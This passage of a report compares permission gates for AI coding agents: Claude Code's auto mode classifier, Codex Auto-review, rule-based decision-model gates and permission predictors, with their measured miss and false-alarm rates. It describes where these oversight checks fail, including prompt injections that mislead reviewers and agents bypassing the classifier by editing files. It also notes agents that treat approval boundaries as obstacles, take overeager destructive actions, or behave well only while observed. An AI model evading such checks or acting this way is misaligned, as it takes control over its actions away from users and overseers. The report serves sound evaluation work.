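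Willison wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Within three weeks, evidence emerged against reading it too broadly. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* says that the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack from outside the 72 scenarios that succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in 60–80% of a small number of runs.

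### Tests by outside researchers

The first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), had already appeared in April. It studied requests in which the user's aim is clear but its limits are not. Its 128 prompts asked an agent to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The prompts varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they might cover and whether they concerned live systems. For each prompt, a fixed policy determined which items the user had authorised the agent to touch. Similar-looking items that belonged to someone else sat beside the authorised ones.

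The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode, attempted 253 actions that would change something. A second model compared each action with the policy. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 44.

| | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 actions that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
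| 93 file edits that it didn't review | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

More than a third of the actions were file edits, which skip the classifier. Some of the simulated environments kept their list of jobs or stored files in the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing an item, it often edited the list instead. This bypassed the gate, though the agent wasn't trying to evade it. The pattern may be partly an artefact of the simulation, since in many real systems such an edit would only damage a list. However, Ji and colleagues point out that some teams manage their infrastructure through files of this kind, where an edit can have consequences that version control doesn't reverse.

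The middle row is more troubling for the classifier itself, which missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it reviewed, against 17% in Anthropic's test, and blocked almost a third of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues stress that the two miss rates aren't comparable, because they designed every prompt to be ambiguous while Anthropic's cases arose in ordinary work. Their result shouldn't be read as the miss rate for a typical user. It does show that the classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of danger, and vague requests to clean things up are not rare. Among the branch deletions, which are close to Anthropic's example of what auto mode should block, the classifier let through 17 of 22 dangerous actions.

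The classifier was more likely to stop commands that affected many items than ones that removed a single wrong item, although differences between the tasks explain part of this. Ji and colleagues suspect that it relies on how sweeping a command looks. Deleting one named branch looks routine, and Claude Code doesn't give the classifier the tool output that would show the branch belongs to a colleague. On live systems, the classifier caught somewhat more of the dangerous actions, but its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

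Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with no gate. The classifier has changed since April, and several of the later rules address these situations. But according to the current documentation, auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. For requests like these, asking the user a question would often be the best safeguard.

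A second independent study, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), concerns commands whose text doesn't show their effects. Its example is "make clean", which runs whatever clean-up instructions a file in the project contains. It can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A classifier that receives only the command can't distinguish the two cases. Anthropic's rule about judging the contents of a script covers scripts that the agent wrote during the session, but not a file that was already there.

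In tests on 682 tasks where a plausible request could lead to harm, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with an agent that had no gate. In a second set of 102 tasks, where the user asked the agent to run a tool with hidden destructive behaviour, harm occurred in 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without a gate. The difference in the second set is nine tasks, each run once, so it could be due to chance. The ungated agent also ran in a different program, which may explain part of either difference.

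Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code with a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier. They therefore tested the design of auto mode, meaning its rules and what the classifier receives, and not the product that Anthropic's customers use.

Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project without network access. It then gives an approving model a short report of what changed, and keeps or discards the changes depending on the model's verdict. When they replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with Caper, using the same two models, harm fell to 10.0% on the first set and 6.9% on the second.

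They also made a harmless twin of each task in the second set, with the same request and command but a tool that did no damage. Without the report, an approving model that read the whole conversation blocked 61.8% of the twins, because nothing in the conversation showed that they were safe. With the report, the model was equally strict but had better evidence, and it blocked 1.0%.

Running the command first adds about half a second if the command is then allowed, but the method works only for effects that the program can undo, which rules out emails and payments. Wu and colleagues didn't test the method against code written to behave well while being observed.

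### From research preview to default

Auto mode began as an optional research preview for business teams, and Anthropic advised using it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the individual and team plans (Hall 2026, *PSA*). People who had already chosen another mode kept it. Anthropic also stopped charging users on those plans for the classifier's computation, which removed a reason to turn auto mode off.

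In the autumn, auto mode also became the default for large organisations and for customers who reach Claude through other cloud providers. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Scripted runs with no person present still begin in manual mode and refuse any action that would need approval, unless the developer has arranged for it. Sessions in organisations with a special configuration for American health-privacy law also begin in manual mode, although users can switch.

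In October, Anthropic began to extend auto mode beyond coding. It turned the mode on by default in Claude Science, its application for researchers, according to its release notes for 21 October (Anthropic, 2026). The next day, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the individual and team plans during the following week. It would email administrators of larger organisations before the change reached them.

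There is less evidence for auto mode outside Claude Code. Anthropic tested auto mode before making it the default in Claude Code and used the findings to improve it in all its products, but it says the published data cover only Claude Code. An assistant that handles email and documents takes different actions, fewer of which can be undone through version control, so error rates measured on shell commands may not apply to it.

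Anthropic kept user approval in its most independent product, Claude Duet. Duet, introduced on 21 October, works in the background on a user's email, calendar and accounts. Inc. Russia reports that the classifier from Claude Code checks its actions. Duet still asks for permission before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*. It can't trade securities or move money between accounts even if the user approves.

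## OpenAI's Auto-review: a second agent at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026, about a month after Anthropic introduced auto mode. Both use a model to answer permission prompts, but Auto-review's model checks far fewer actions because Codex relies on its sandbox to contain the rest. With the usual settings, the agent can read files, edit those in designated folders and run local commands, but it has no network access. It needs approval only to go beyond these limits.

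Until then, users could approve each such request themselves or choose Full Access, which removes the limits. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts lead people to choose Full Access or set rules so broad that they defeat the sandbox. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another, unrestricted Codex agent.

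According to OpenAI's documentation, the user is the default reviewer, and someone has to change a setting to use Auto-review instead. By the end of April, sessions with Auto-review accounted for most of the text that the desktop version of Codex processed within OpenAI.

### From the sandbox to the reviewer

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the feature, five kinds of request go to the reviewer:

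- shell commands that the agent asks to run with wider permissions than the sandbox gives
- network requests that the sandbox or a policy blocks
- file edits outside the permitted folders
- calls to MCP tools or connected apps whose labels or settings require approval
- visits to a new website in the agent's browser

The fourth kind depends partly on labels that a tool's developer supplies. Yao and colleagues found that some destructive tools carry false labels, and a call to one of these tools might never reach the reviewer.

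The reviewer is also a Codex agent. It receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible messages, the relevant tool calls with their output, and the exact action awaiting approval, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing context, though it rarely does. In the first version, described in the Codex code change *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, the reviewer worked in a read-only sandbox and could not request approval for its own actions.

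OpenAI gives its Codex reviewer the agent's prose and the tool output, both of which Anthropic withholds from its classifier. The reviewer can therefore check whether "job abc123" appeared in a list of the user's own jobs, but it also reads any prompt injection hidden in that list and any excuse the main agent offers. In its early instructions, OpenAI told the reviewer to treat all this material as untrusted evidence, to ignore any commands inside it, and to become more cautious when part of the transcript was missing. In OpenAI's own adversarial testing, people and automated attackers still found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving a command.

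According to Daniel Vaughan's *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026), the reviewer rates the risk of an action from low to critical and, separately, the user's authorisation for it from unknown to high. Deleting old branches would therefore get the same risk rating whether the user asked to "clean up old branches" or named each branch, but the authorisation rating would differ. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the reviewer can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one that the user has sufficiently authorised. The first version approved any action with a risk score below 80, so one score had to reflect both the danger and the user's wishes.

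Both judgments follow a written policy, which OpenAI publishes with the Codex code. Companies can replace part of it with their own rules, which take precedence over an individual user's rules.

### Why the agent doesn't review itself

Trębacz and colleagues argue against letting the main agent judge its own requests, because OpenAI optimises it to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat the approval boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run, so it isn't under the same pressure. Using a separate model call also lets OpenAI test and improve the approval policy separately from the main agent.

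Auto-review separates the agent's role from the reviewer's, but both can use the same model. At first the reviewer used GPT-5.4, which was also OpenAI's main model for Codex. When both use the same model, the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. For example, if the agent misreads a project's layout and assumes that a folder is disposable, a reviewer reading the same transcript could easily do the same.

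When the reviewer denies a request, the main agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround, so it must find a materially safer way or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Auto mode has similar limits, but when it reaches one in an interactive session, it goes back to prompting the user.

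After a denial, the user can approve one retry of the exact action. The reviewer examines the retry too and takes the user's approval into account, but it can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. For those actions, the overseer is the organisation that wrote the policy rather than the user.

### Where 10,000 actions went

OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 internal actions also records what the agent did after each denial:

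| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have prompted the user for each of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox. With Auto-review, the user had to respond three times, a 240-fold reduction. Trębacz and colleagues put the usual reduction at roughly 200-fold.

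The snapshot only counts outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the seven denials were correct or whether any of the 713 approvals were mistakes. If all seven denials were correct and the reviewer caught 90% of dangerous requests, we would expect it to have approved about one dangerous request.

The proportion of actions that need review can also be very different elsewhere. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that the reviewer accounted for far more of a month's 12,092 turns than the models the team had chosen. A turn isn't the same as an action, so this doesn't give a review rate, but it suggests that the team's ordinary work often reached the sandbox's limits.

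OpenAI advises such users to adjust the boundary before teaching the reviewer to approve routine requests. Its own staff have a development folder open to edits and rules that let common read-only commands run outside the sandbox. The snapshot probably reflects some of that tuning.

### Agreement with users who approved

Before using Auto-review internally, OpenAI tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved in a sample of sessions from March 2026. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them.

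Trębacz and colleagues present this as a measure of usability, and it shows that Auto-review would seldom have interrupted work that users allowed. It would be a misleading measure of safety, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The comparison also leaves out the requests that users refused, which are most likely to test whether the reviewer can recognise danger.

Even the disagreements don't show whether the reviewer or the user was right. Suppose users approved 1,000 requests and the reviewer denied nine of them. The nine might all be harmless requests that the reviewer needlessly blocked, or they might all be dangerous commands that tired users approved without enough thought. The reviewer would agree with users 99.1% of the time either way. OpenAI lists users approving commands they don't understand among its reasons for building Auto-review, so it can't treat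 their approvals as proof of safety.

OpenAI also reports an "effective approval rate" of 99.93% across all actions, including those that ran inside the sandbox, which the reviewer never examined. This matches the snapshot, where 7 of 10,000 actions were denied.

### Recall on synthetic dangers

Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure recall, so OpenAI used existing tests and synthetic cases.

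| Test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions: unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections in three categories: running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injections in all categories, including destructive deletion and data tampering | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench (Hard), a test on whole runs | 96.1% |

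The first figure implies that the reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions, compared with 17% for auto mode in Anthropic's March test. But Anthropic's cases came from real sessions, while OpenAI's were synthetic and may have been more obvious. OpenAI also doesn't report how many cases each test contained, so readers can't calculate the margin of error.

Recall on prompt injections depends heavily on which categories are counted. OpenAI's main result is 99.3%, but a footnote gives 90.2% with more categories included. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and its researchers often agreed, so some of those cases may not belong in a test of dangerous actions. But the researchers didn't always agree, so some of the misses were real, and recall on the added categories must have been considerably below the average. If the test had only the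 five named categories, all of equal size, recall on the two added ones would be about 77%.

Recall on synthetic injections doesn't predict how many attacks will fail in practice. In the Trajectory Labs test, Auto-review stopped only about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, although some of the rest may have done their harm without coming up for review.

On MonitoringBench, OpenAI counts a run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, so longer runs give the reviewer more chances. A reviewer that rejected 1% of actions at random would flag about 39% of runs with 50 reviewed actions. The reported 96.1% is far higher, but OpenAI doesn't give the share of harmless runs that the reviewer also flags, which is needed to interpret the result. The reviewer might also reject an action only after the damage is done, or reject an action other than the harmful one.

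### Which model reviews now

All these results date from April 2026, when OpenAI said the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to low reasoning effort. OpenAI doesn't document which model it uses now.

The public code stopped naming the reviewer's model before the results appeared. Daniel Vaughan's *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026) describes a change on 16 April that replaced the name "gpt-5.4" with "codex-auto-review". OpenAI's servers decide which model that name refers to, so OpenAI can swap the model without changing the program on the user's computer. On 31 August, OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.4 from Codex for people who sign in with ChatGPT and recommended GPT-5.6 Terra as the replacement. OpenAI's release note doesn't mention the reviewer.

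The one hint about its successor comes from Aident AI's *Codex Auto-Review Model Not Found*, a software vendor's troubleshooting guide, which describes a fault that made the hidden reviewer appear in some menus as a second entry for GPT-5.6 Terra. This evidence is weak and may be out of date. According to Blake Crosley's *Codex CLI Guide 2026*, by late November Codex listed the GPT-5.6 models as legacy models, while OpenAI was still changing Auto-review. When the customer on the forum asked which model was reviewing, the replies gave only the name "codex-auto-review".

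OpenAI doesn't document any training on logged decisions either. The new name isn't evidence of how OpenAI trained the model, though Vaughan takes it as a sign of a purpose-built one, possibly smaller and trained for reviews. OpenAI does log users' prompts, approval decisions and tool results, and describes using these logs to investigate security alerts and find where Codex needs tuning. It also suggests that users have Codex analyse saved review sessions before they change their policy or permissions. Past decisions can therefore influence later ones, but in the documented process a person reads them and edits a rule.

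The April error rates become less informative when the reviewer's model changes. OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and the user's intent, so a newer reviewer may well perform better, but OpenAI has not published results for one.

### A gate at the boundary or at most commands

Auto mode sends nearly every shell command that could change something to its classifier, whether or not the command would leave the project. Auto-review's gate stands at a technical boundary instead. The two designs therefore examine different actions, as these examples with typical settings show:

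| Proposed action | Auto-review | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Delete branches on the team's server | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| Run a clean-up command that deletes unsaved work in the project folder | Not reviewed | Reviewed |
| Edit an ordinary project file incorrectly | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |
| Send project data to a website on the network allowlist | Not reviewed | Reviewed |

The sandbox boundary greatly reduces the number of reviews, and so the number of false alarms. If the reviewer denied 0.9% of harmless requests, 720 reviews would produce six or seven false alarms, while reviewing all 10,000 actions would produce 90. The real difference might be smaller, since many actions inside the sandbox are easy to recognise as harmless.

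A sandbox also responds to what a program does. If an innocent-looking test script tries to contact an unknown server, the connection fails, even though nothing in the command would have led a classifier to block it. A command loses this protection once the reviewer lets it run outside the sandbox, so the reviewer has to anticipate everything the command might do, the same difficulty that Wu and colleagues demonstrated for auto mode.

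Placing the gate at the boundary has the drawback that the reviewer's recall applies only to the dangerous actions that reach it. If a share *q* of dangerous actions reaches a gate, and the gate catches a share *r* of those, it catches *q* × *r* of the total. In Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode, 64% of dangerous actions reached the classifier, which caught 30% of them, or 19% of all dangerous actions. OpenAI reports an *r* of 90.3% for Auto-review but does not report *q*. If half of all dangerous actions bypassed the gate, it would catch 45% of the total.

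The product counts all misses equally, which understates how much a sandbox limits the damage. An action inside the boundary can destroy the user's project, but it normally can't reach the company's servers or send its secrets to a stranger. How serious Auto-review's misses are therefore depends on what people have put inside the boundary. Losing the only copy of a dataset, for example, is much worse than losing a folder of drafts under version control.

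People also move the boundary when they permit extra folders or commands, and each addition reduces the number of reviews and increases what the agent can do unexamined. OpenAI recommends narrow exceptions, such as one for a project's test command, over a general one for Python. Auto mode automatically suspends the broadest rules, whereas OpenAI only warns against them in its documentation.

Harm inside the sandbox has to be found some other way, and OpenAI cautions that this includes harm by a model hiding its intentions. When security software on an employee's computer raises an alert about Codex, a separate AI agent reads the logs and passes its analysis to the security team. The analysis can explain an unusual action after it has run. But the software may not raise an alert when Codex deletes files in a project folder, because coding agents routinely do this.

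## Written rules in place of past decisions

A blocker trained on past decisions has to infer the overseer's standard from examples. Auto mode and Auto-review use written instructions instead, but a language model still has to weigh the danger against the user's wishes and decide. In another design, the model only answers narrow factual questions about a proposed action, such as whether it permanently deletes data, and ordinary code uses the answers to decide whether to allow, block or ask.

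### From a rule to a decision

Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, describes a gate of this kind that his employer, Agent Approve, is developing. Each rule pairs a description of an action with a default decision. By default, the gate blocks permanent deletions, asks the user about deployments to production and allows read-only inspection. Users can pick rules from a library or write their own. For each rule, the gate's model returns the probability that the description fits the agent's action.

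One of Beno's test cases is a chain of three commands. The first and last only display information, but the middle one discards the latest commit and any unsaved edits. The model receives the whole chain with 27 questions, one of which asks whether the action discards uncommitted changes. The instructions tell it not to decide whether the action should run, and not to treat the user's permission as changing what the action does. A rule matches if the probability of a yes is at least 0.5. A rule that restricts the agent matches if any part of the chain fits it, so the harmless commands don't prevent a match, while a rule that allows actions has to cover the whole chain.

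This gate is easier to inspect and change than a blocker trained on vetoes. The matched rule shows the reason for a decision, which a stored veto doesn't record. A company that wants agents to ask before deploying software can add that rule immediately, whereas a blocker would need examples of refused deployments. Approvals from tired users also can't distort the standard, because the model doesn't learn from them. The model reads the current rules every time, so a rule change doesn't require retraining. In Anthropic's chatbot filters, the classifier had to be retrained when the rules changed, because they were used to generate its training data.

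### Models that return only probabilities

Checking every action against dozens of rules would be slow and expensive with a model that writes out its answers. According to *GLiDE* (2026), each piece of generated text needs another pass through the network, a program then has to extract the answer, and the text doesn't directly give the probability of each option. A decision model avoids these problems by taking a description of a situation, a question and a list of options, and returning a probability for each option in a single pass. For a parcel that arrived damaged, it might return 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalation and 0.04 for asking the customer for more information.

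The start-up TypeSafe brought this type of model to market in September 2026 with Jev. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), claims that Jev responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds and gives a price of about four cents per million input tokens. OpenAI, Cloudflare and Microsoft released competing models within weeks. Developers soon tried Jev as a gate. According to ETV Bharat's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Launches Jev, A Chatbot That Makes Decisions Instead Of Text* (2026), an engineer at the software company Vercel reported that Jev checked the safety of commands more accurately than the OpenAI model the company had been using, and 5 to 18 times faster.

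Jev can't return an answer outside the list, and Almeida's claim that it can't hallucinate means only this. It can still choose the wrong answer. Almeida also describes its probabilities as calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, found that its calibration depended on the task. The average gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy was about 3 percentage points on office workflows and on customer requests, but 25 points on four social-science tasks.

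They also found that Jev doesn't always follow the written description of an answer. In one test, they swapped the labels "yes" and "no" between the two descriptions. Jev switched to the opposite description for about half of the workflow questions, apparently because it relied on the familiar word. Neutral names such as digits almost removed the problem, and four of the other models changed at most 6.5% of their answers. Beno's questions use "yes" in its normal sense, so the finding doesn't undermine his results, but it is a reason to test any rule before relying on it.

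### 2,643 invented tool calls

Agent Approve's users keep their tool calls private, so Beno built a synthetic dataset of 2,643 calls based on 106 scenarios, such as cleaning up a repository or messaging a colleague. GPT-6 wrote the calls and labelled them against 28 rules. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled them again from a written rulebook, without access to the first labels. The two models agreed on 99.9% of labels, and Beno's process then settled the rest. Some calls only look dangerous, such as a dry run, which lists what a command would delete without deleting it, or a deletion command quoted inside a note.

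Beno sealed 1,108 of the calls, from 44 scenarios, before running any model on them. No scenario had calls in both the development set and this holdout, so the test didn't consist of near copies of earlier cases. He then tested 22 decision models and two general language models. In the main test, each model received the tool call and technical details such as the working folder, but not the user's request.

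The recall and false-positive rate in this study refer to single rules. A user is more likely to notice how often the gate interrupts harmless work, and any one of the 23 restrictive rules in the main test can cause an interruption. If each rule wrongly matched with probability *f*, independently of the others, the share of harmless actions interrupted would be:

1 − (1 − *f*)²³

With a one-sentence definition of each rule, version 1.14 of Jev had a false-positive rate of 2.49% per rule, which would interrupt 44% of harmless actions if the rules misfired independently. It actually interrupted 30.6% of 252 harmless actions, possibly because several rules tend to misfire on the same action. This rate is still far too high for a gate meant to reduce prompts. With the same definitions, the eight leading models had a recall of 85–90% and interrupted 12–32% of harmless actions.

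### Saying where the line lies

Beno then added examples and counterexamples to each definition, which Claude Opus 5.5 had written without access to the test cases. Recall rose on all 23 models in this comparison, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. (The vendor had withdrawn the remaining model.) These are five of them:

| Model | Recall, definitions only | Recall, with examples | Harmless actions interrupted, definitions only | Harmless actions interrupted, with examples |
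|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 89.3% | 98.2% | 30.6% | 4.8% |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 89.3% | 98.6% | 11.5% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 87.0% | 98.5% | 21.8% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a general model | 69.5% | 92.5% | 11.9% | 16.3% |
| Clef Flash | 54.0% | 80.1% | 12.3% | 11.1% |

The longer rules reduced both misses and false alarms on most models. A change of threshold can't reduce both, so the longer rules must have given the models information that the definitions lacked.

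The rule on permanent deletion shows what was missing. Its definition covers deleting or clearing files, folders, database records and stored objects instead of moving them to a recoverable trash. It leaves unclear whether deleting a branch or replacing a file's contents counts. The counterexamples exclude both, and other rules cover them.

Examples could also help in a shallower way, by giving the model command names to match. Beno tested this by replacing the names of commands, tools, services and paths with descriptions of what they do. Recall changed by at most half a point for the ten strongest models and fell by 2 to 10 points for six weaker ones. Words such as "push" and "reset" stayed in the text, so the test didn't remove every verbal cue.

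In another test, Beno kept the names but turned the lists into ordinary paragraphs. Three strong models, including Jev 1.14, again stayed within half a point, while Clef Flash lost 6.4 points. For strong models, the format mattered little, and most of the gain came from stating where the boundary is. Who wrote the examples also mattered little, since a second set that GPT-6 wrote independently raised Jev's recall to 97.8%.

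Part of the gain comes from how Beno graded the answers. The labels followed the rulebook, and the models that wrote the examples had read it, so the longer rules gave the tested models more information about the grading standard. Beno acknowledges that some misses with the short definitions may be defensible, narrower readings of the rule. A recall of 98% therefore measures how faithfully a model applies a given rule, not whether a user would have chosen the same rule.

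### New scenarios and long commands

Beno had 16 more scenarios, with 320 new cases, written after the first studies to check that the rules didn't work only on the original scenarios. Adding examples improved recall for 22 of 23 models. Jev 1.14's recall rose from 84.6% to 95.6%, and it interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions instead of 15. Recall was slightly lower than on the main test, as expected with less familiar material. Beno had already used these cases in an earlier comparison, and calls this comparison exploratory.

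Truncating long actions caused a larger loss. When Beno cut actions longer than 16 kilobytes to their first 16 kilobytes, recall fell by 9 to 39 points on 19 of 21 models. Ten models given the longer rules all fell from 100% to 65.2%. The test used only 20 actions, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but the identical scores suggest that the models failed because the evidence had been cut. Better rules can't help a model judge text it doesn't receive. Agent Approve plans to send oversized actions to a decision model that accepts longer inputs.

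Speed was less of an obstacle, since Jev 1.14 took a median of 120 milliseconds to check an action against all the rules. It cost 46 cents per thousand requests, which is low enough for a gate to examine every tool call, including the edits to project files that auto mode and Auto-review normally let through without review.

### Decisions that a matched rule doesn't settle

The rule on permanent deletion also covers folders of generated files, which developers delete routinely and can recreate with one command. A gate that applied the rule perfectly would block these deletions by default. The 4.8% interruption rate would not include them, because Beno counts an action as harmless only if no restrictive rule applies to it, so the rate doesn't estimate how often a developer would be interrupted. As with Wang and colleagues' temporary files, a gate can use the wording of a rule to identify a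 deletion, but not to determine whether a particular user would mind it.

A model that judges only whether an action deletes something, and not whether the user permitted it, can't mistake a vague request for consent, as auto mode's classifier did. But someone still has to decide whether to permit the action, either by adjusting the rules beforehand or by answering a prompt.

Beno also excludes from the scores the 1.5% of labels that nobody could determine from the tool call alone. A command like "make clean" raises this problem because its effect depends on a file in the project. Such cases may be more common in real work than in a synthetic dataset. Beno tested a version that supplies trusted facts about the project, but he lists as an open question how many misses this context would prevent.

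The labels may also be unreliable, because models wrote and labelled every case, and people reviewed only development cases before the test. Two models that agree on 99.9% of labels can still make the same mistakes. Beno also has a commercial interest in the design, though he has released the dataset, the rules and the code, so others can check the results.

Beno also did not test the gate against someone trying to defeat it. The dataset includes some prompt injections, but he does not claim that the gate is adversarially robust. He cites *JevOut* (2026), in which Xu, Song and colleagues found that carefully chosen but ordinary-looking background details could turn Jev's correct decisions into errors.

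### Where trained classifiers still win

Rafe and Das compared decision models with classifiers trained on each task's own labels, and the trained classifiers usually did better. A fine-tuned model with fewer than half a billion parameters chose the correct option in 79.3% of workflow decisions, compared with 73.2% for Jev. On customer requests with 150 possible meanings, it scored 95.3% against Jev's 91.3%. None of the tasks involved approving an agent's tool calls. Jev worked from short descriptions of each option, and Beno's results suggest that fuller ones might have narrowed the gap.

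Labels are most valuable where people apply a standard they haven't written down. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compares ways of sorting reports of attacks by type. For bombings, which have an obvious vocabulary, an untrained language model did about as well as trained classifiers. The meaning of the category "Unknown", however, depended on when the human coders had chosen to use it. There, trained classifiers reached an F1 of 0.61 to 0.65 and untrained models 0.03 to 0.09. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a classifier finds most cases and raises few false alarms. An overseer's sense of when an agent has gone too far may, like "Unknown", depend on an unwritten standard.

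A classifier that learns an unwritten standard also learns the habits of the people who supplied the labels. One decision model in Rafe and Das's study was trained on a collection of social-media posts labelled by emotion. On new posts from that collection, it scored 80% and Jev scored 50%. On comments from another site, where several people had agreed on each label, it scored 62% and Jev scored 60%.

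Developers who use written rules still need labelled decisions, because they have to choose the score at which a rule counts as a match. Beno fixed it at 0.5 for every rule and didn't test alternatives. Rafe and Das chose thresholds on separate labelled data, aiming for at most 5% errors among the decisions that Jev would make alone. Jev could then handle 93% of the customer requests but only 17% of the workflow decisions, and its error rate on the workflow decisions was still 5.8%. Rafe and Das conclude that developers have to set the threshold for each model and task, and check it on further labelled examples.

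## Predicting a user's permissions from earlier answers

Whenever a user answers a permission prompt, the program can store the request and the answer as a labelled example. These examples take no extra work to collect, and they might capture preferences that the user has never written down as rules. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested how well a model could predict a person's answers from earlier ones in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025). All the requests were for personal data, such as a passport number that an agent asked to pass to a travel-booking service, so the results don't directly cover shell commands or deletions.

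### What people agreed to share

The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant on a website built for the study. Each participant answered 20 questions about what the assistant could share. For each piece of data, they could tell the assistant to always share it, share it this time but ask again, withhold it this time but ask again, or never share it. Five of the 20 questions included data that the task didn't require, to imitate a mistaken agent or a dishonest tool.

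Participants often shared unnecessary data. They did so about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they recognised it as unnecessary. None of them gave the appropriate answer for every item, judged by the researchers' list of what each task required.

The answers depended heavily on the subject. People chose "always share" for 56% of items about entertainment but only 22% of those about finance. About 85% of people either allowed everything or refused everything for entertainment and for the smart home, but only 32–44% did so for shopping, finance and travel. People largely agreed about sharing some data, such as what music they listen to, but split almost evenly over account credentials. Younger people and those more familiar with AI tools were more willing to share.

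### Combining a person's history with other people's

The predictor uses these regularities in two ways. One is collaborative filtering, a technique common in recommendation systems. It arranges the answers in a table with a row for each person and a column for each kind of request, then predicts a person's missing answers from those of people who answered similarly elsewhere. The other is in-context learning, in which a language model works from examples in its prompt without retraining. The prompt includes the person's age, education, attitudes to privacy and AI, and earlier answers. Because the model processes these as ordinary text, it can also predict answers about a kind of data that no one has been asked about.

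Wu, Yang and colleagues combined the two by adding the collaborative filter's predictions to the prompt as further examples. They included only the filter's most confident predictions, which covered 35% of requests, because including all of them made the combined system worse.

| Earlier answers in the prompt | Accuracy | Refused requests that the predictor would grant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
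| Answers to 1–4 questions | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| Full history, 4–16 questions | 85.1% | 15.2% |

A short history improves accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. But the test data contained 5,244 permissions and 2,319 refusals, so a program that granted every request would have been right 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the predictor with no history.

The last column counts the permissions the predictor wrongly granted. The paper calls these false positives because it treats a granted permission as the positive result. For a gate that blocks danger, they correspond to false negatives. With a full history, the predictor would have shared data against the user's wishes in about 350 of the 2,319 refusals. It would also have withheld data in about 780 cases where the user was willing to share it, which would be inconvenient but would not expose any data.

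For highly sensitive data, the predictor was usually too cautious, and it would have withheld payment details in 87.5% of the cases where people agreed to share them. It wrongly granted permission most often in the social domain, where it did so for 23.3% of refusals. It also predicted poorly for people whose answers varied by subject. For one participant, who shared freely for travel and health but mostly refused for finance and shopping, it was right only 49% of the time.

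The predictor also gives a confidence score with each answer. If it decides only the requests where that score is at least 0.91, its accuracy rises to 94.4%, but these are just 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer about three in four.

Even these figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers trained and tested it only on "always share" and "never share" answers, which made up less than half of the total. They left out every answer in which someone asked to be consulted again, and those presumably include the hardest decisions. They also measured accuracy as agreement with the user, so a predictor that copied someone's habit of oversharing would score well.

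Another approach is to ask people for their preferences directly. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) used 307 short statements about privacy and 14,682 decisions about smartphone permissions. Language models agreed with the majority decision in up to 86% of cases. This figure does not measure how well they predict one person's answer, since individuals often disagree with the majority.

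### What a logged answer means

A log of approvals doesn't show whether a user agreed with a request or approved it out of habit or haste. Of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline.

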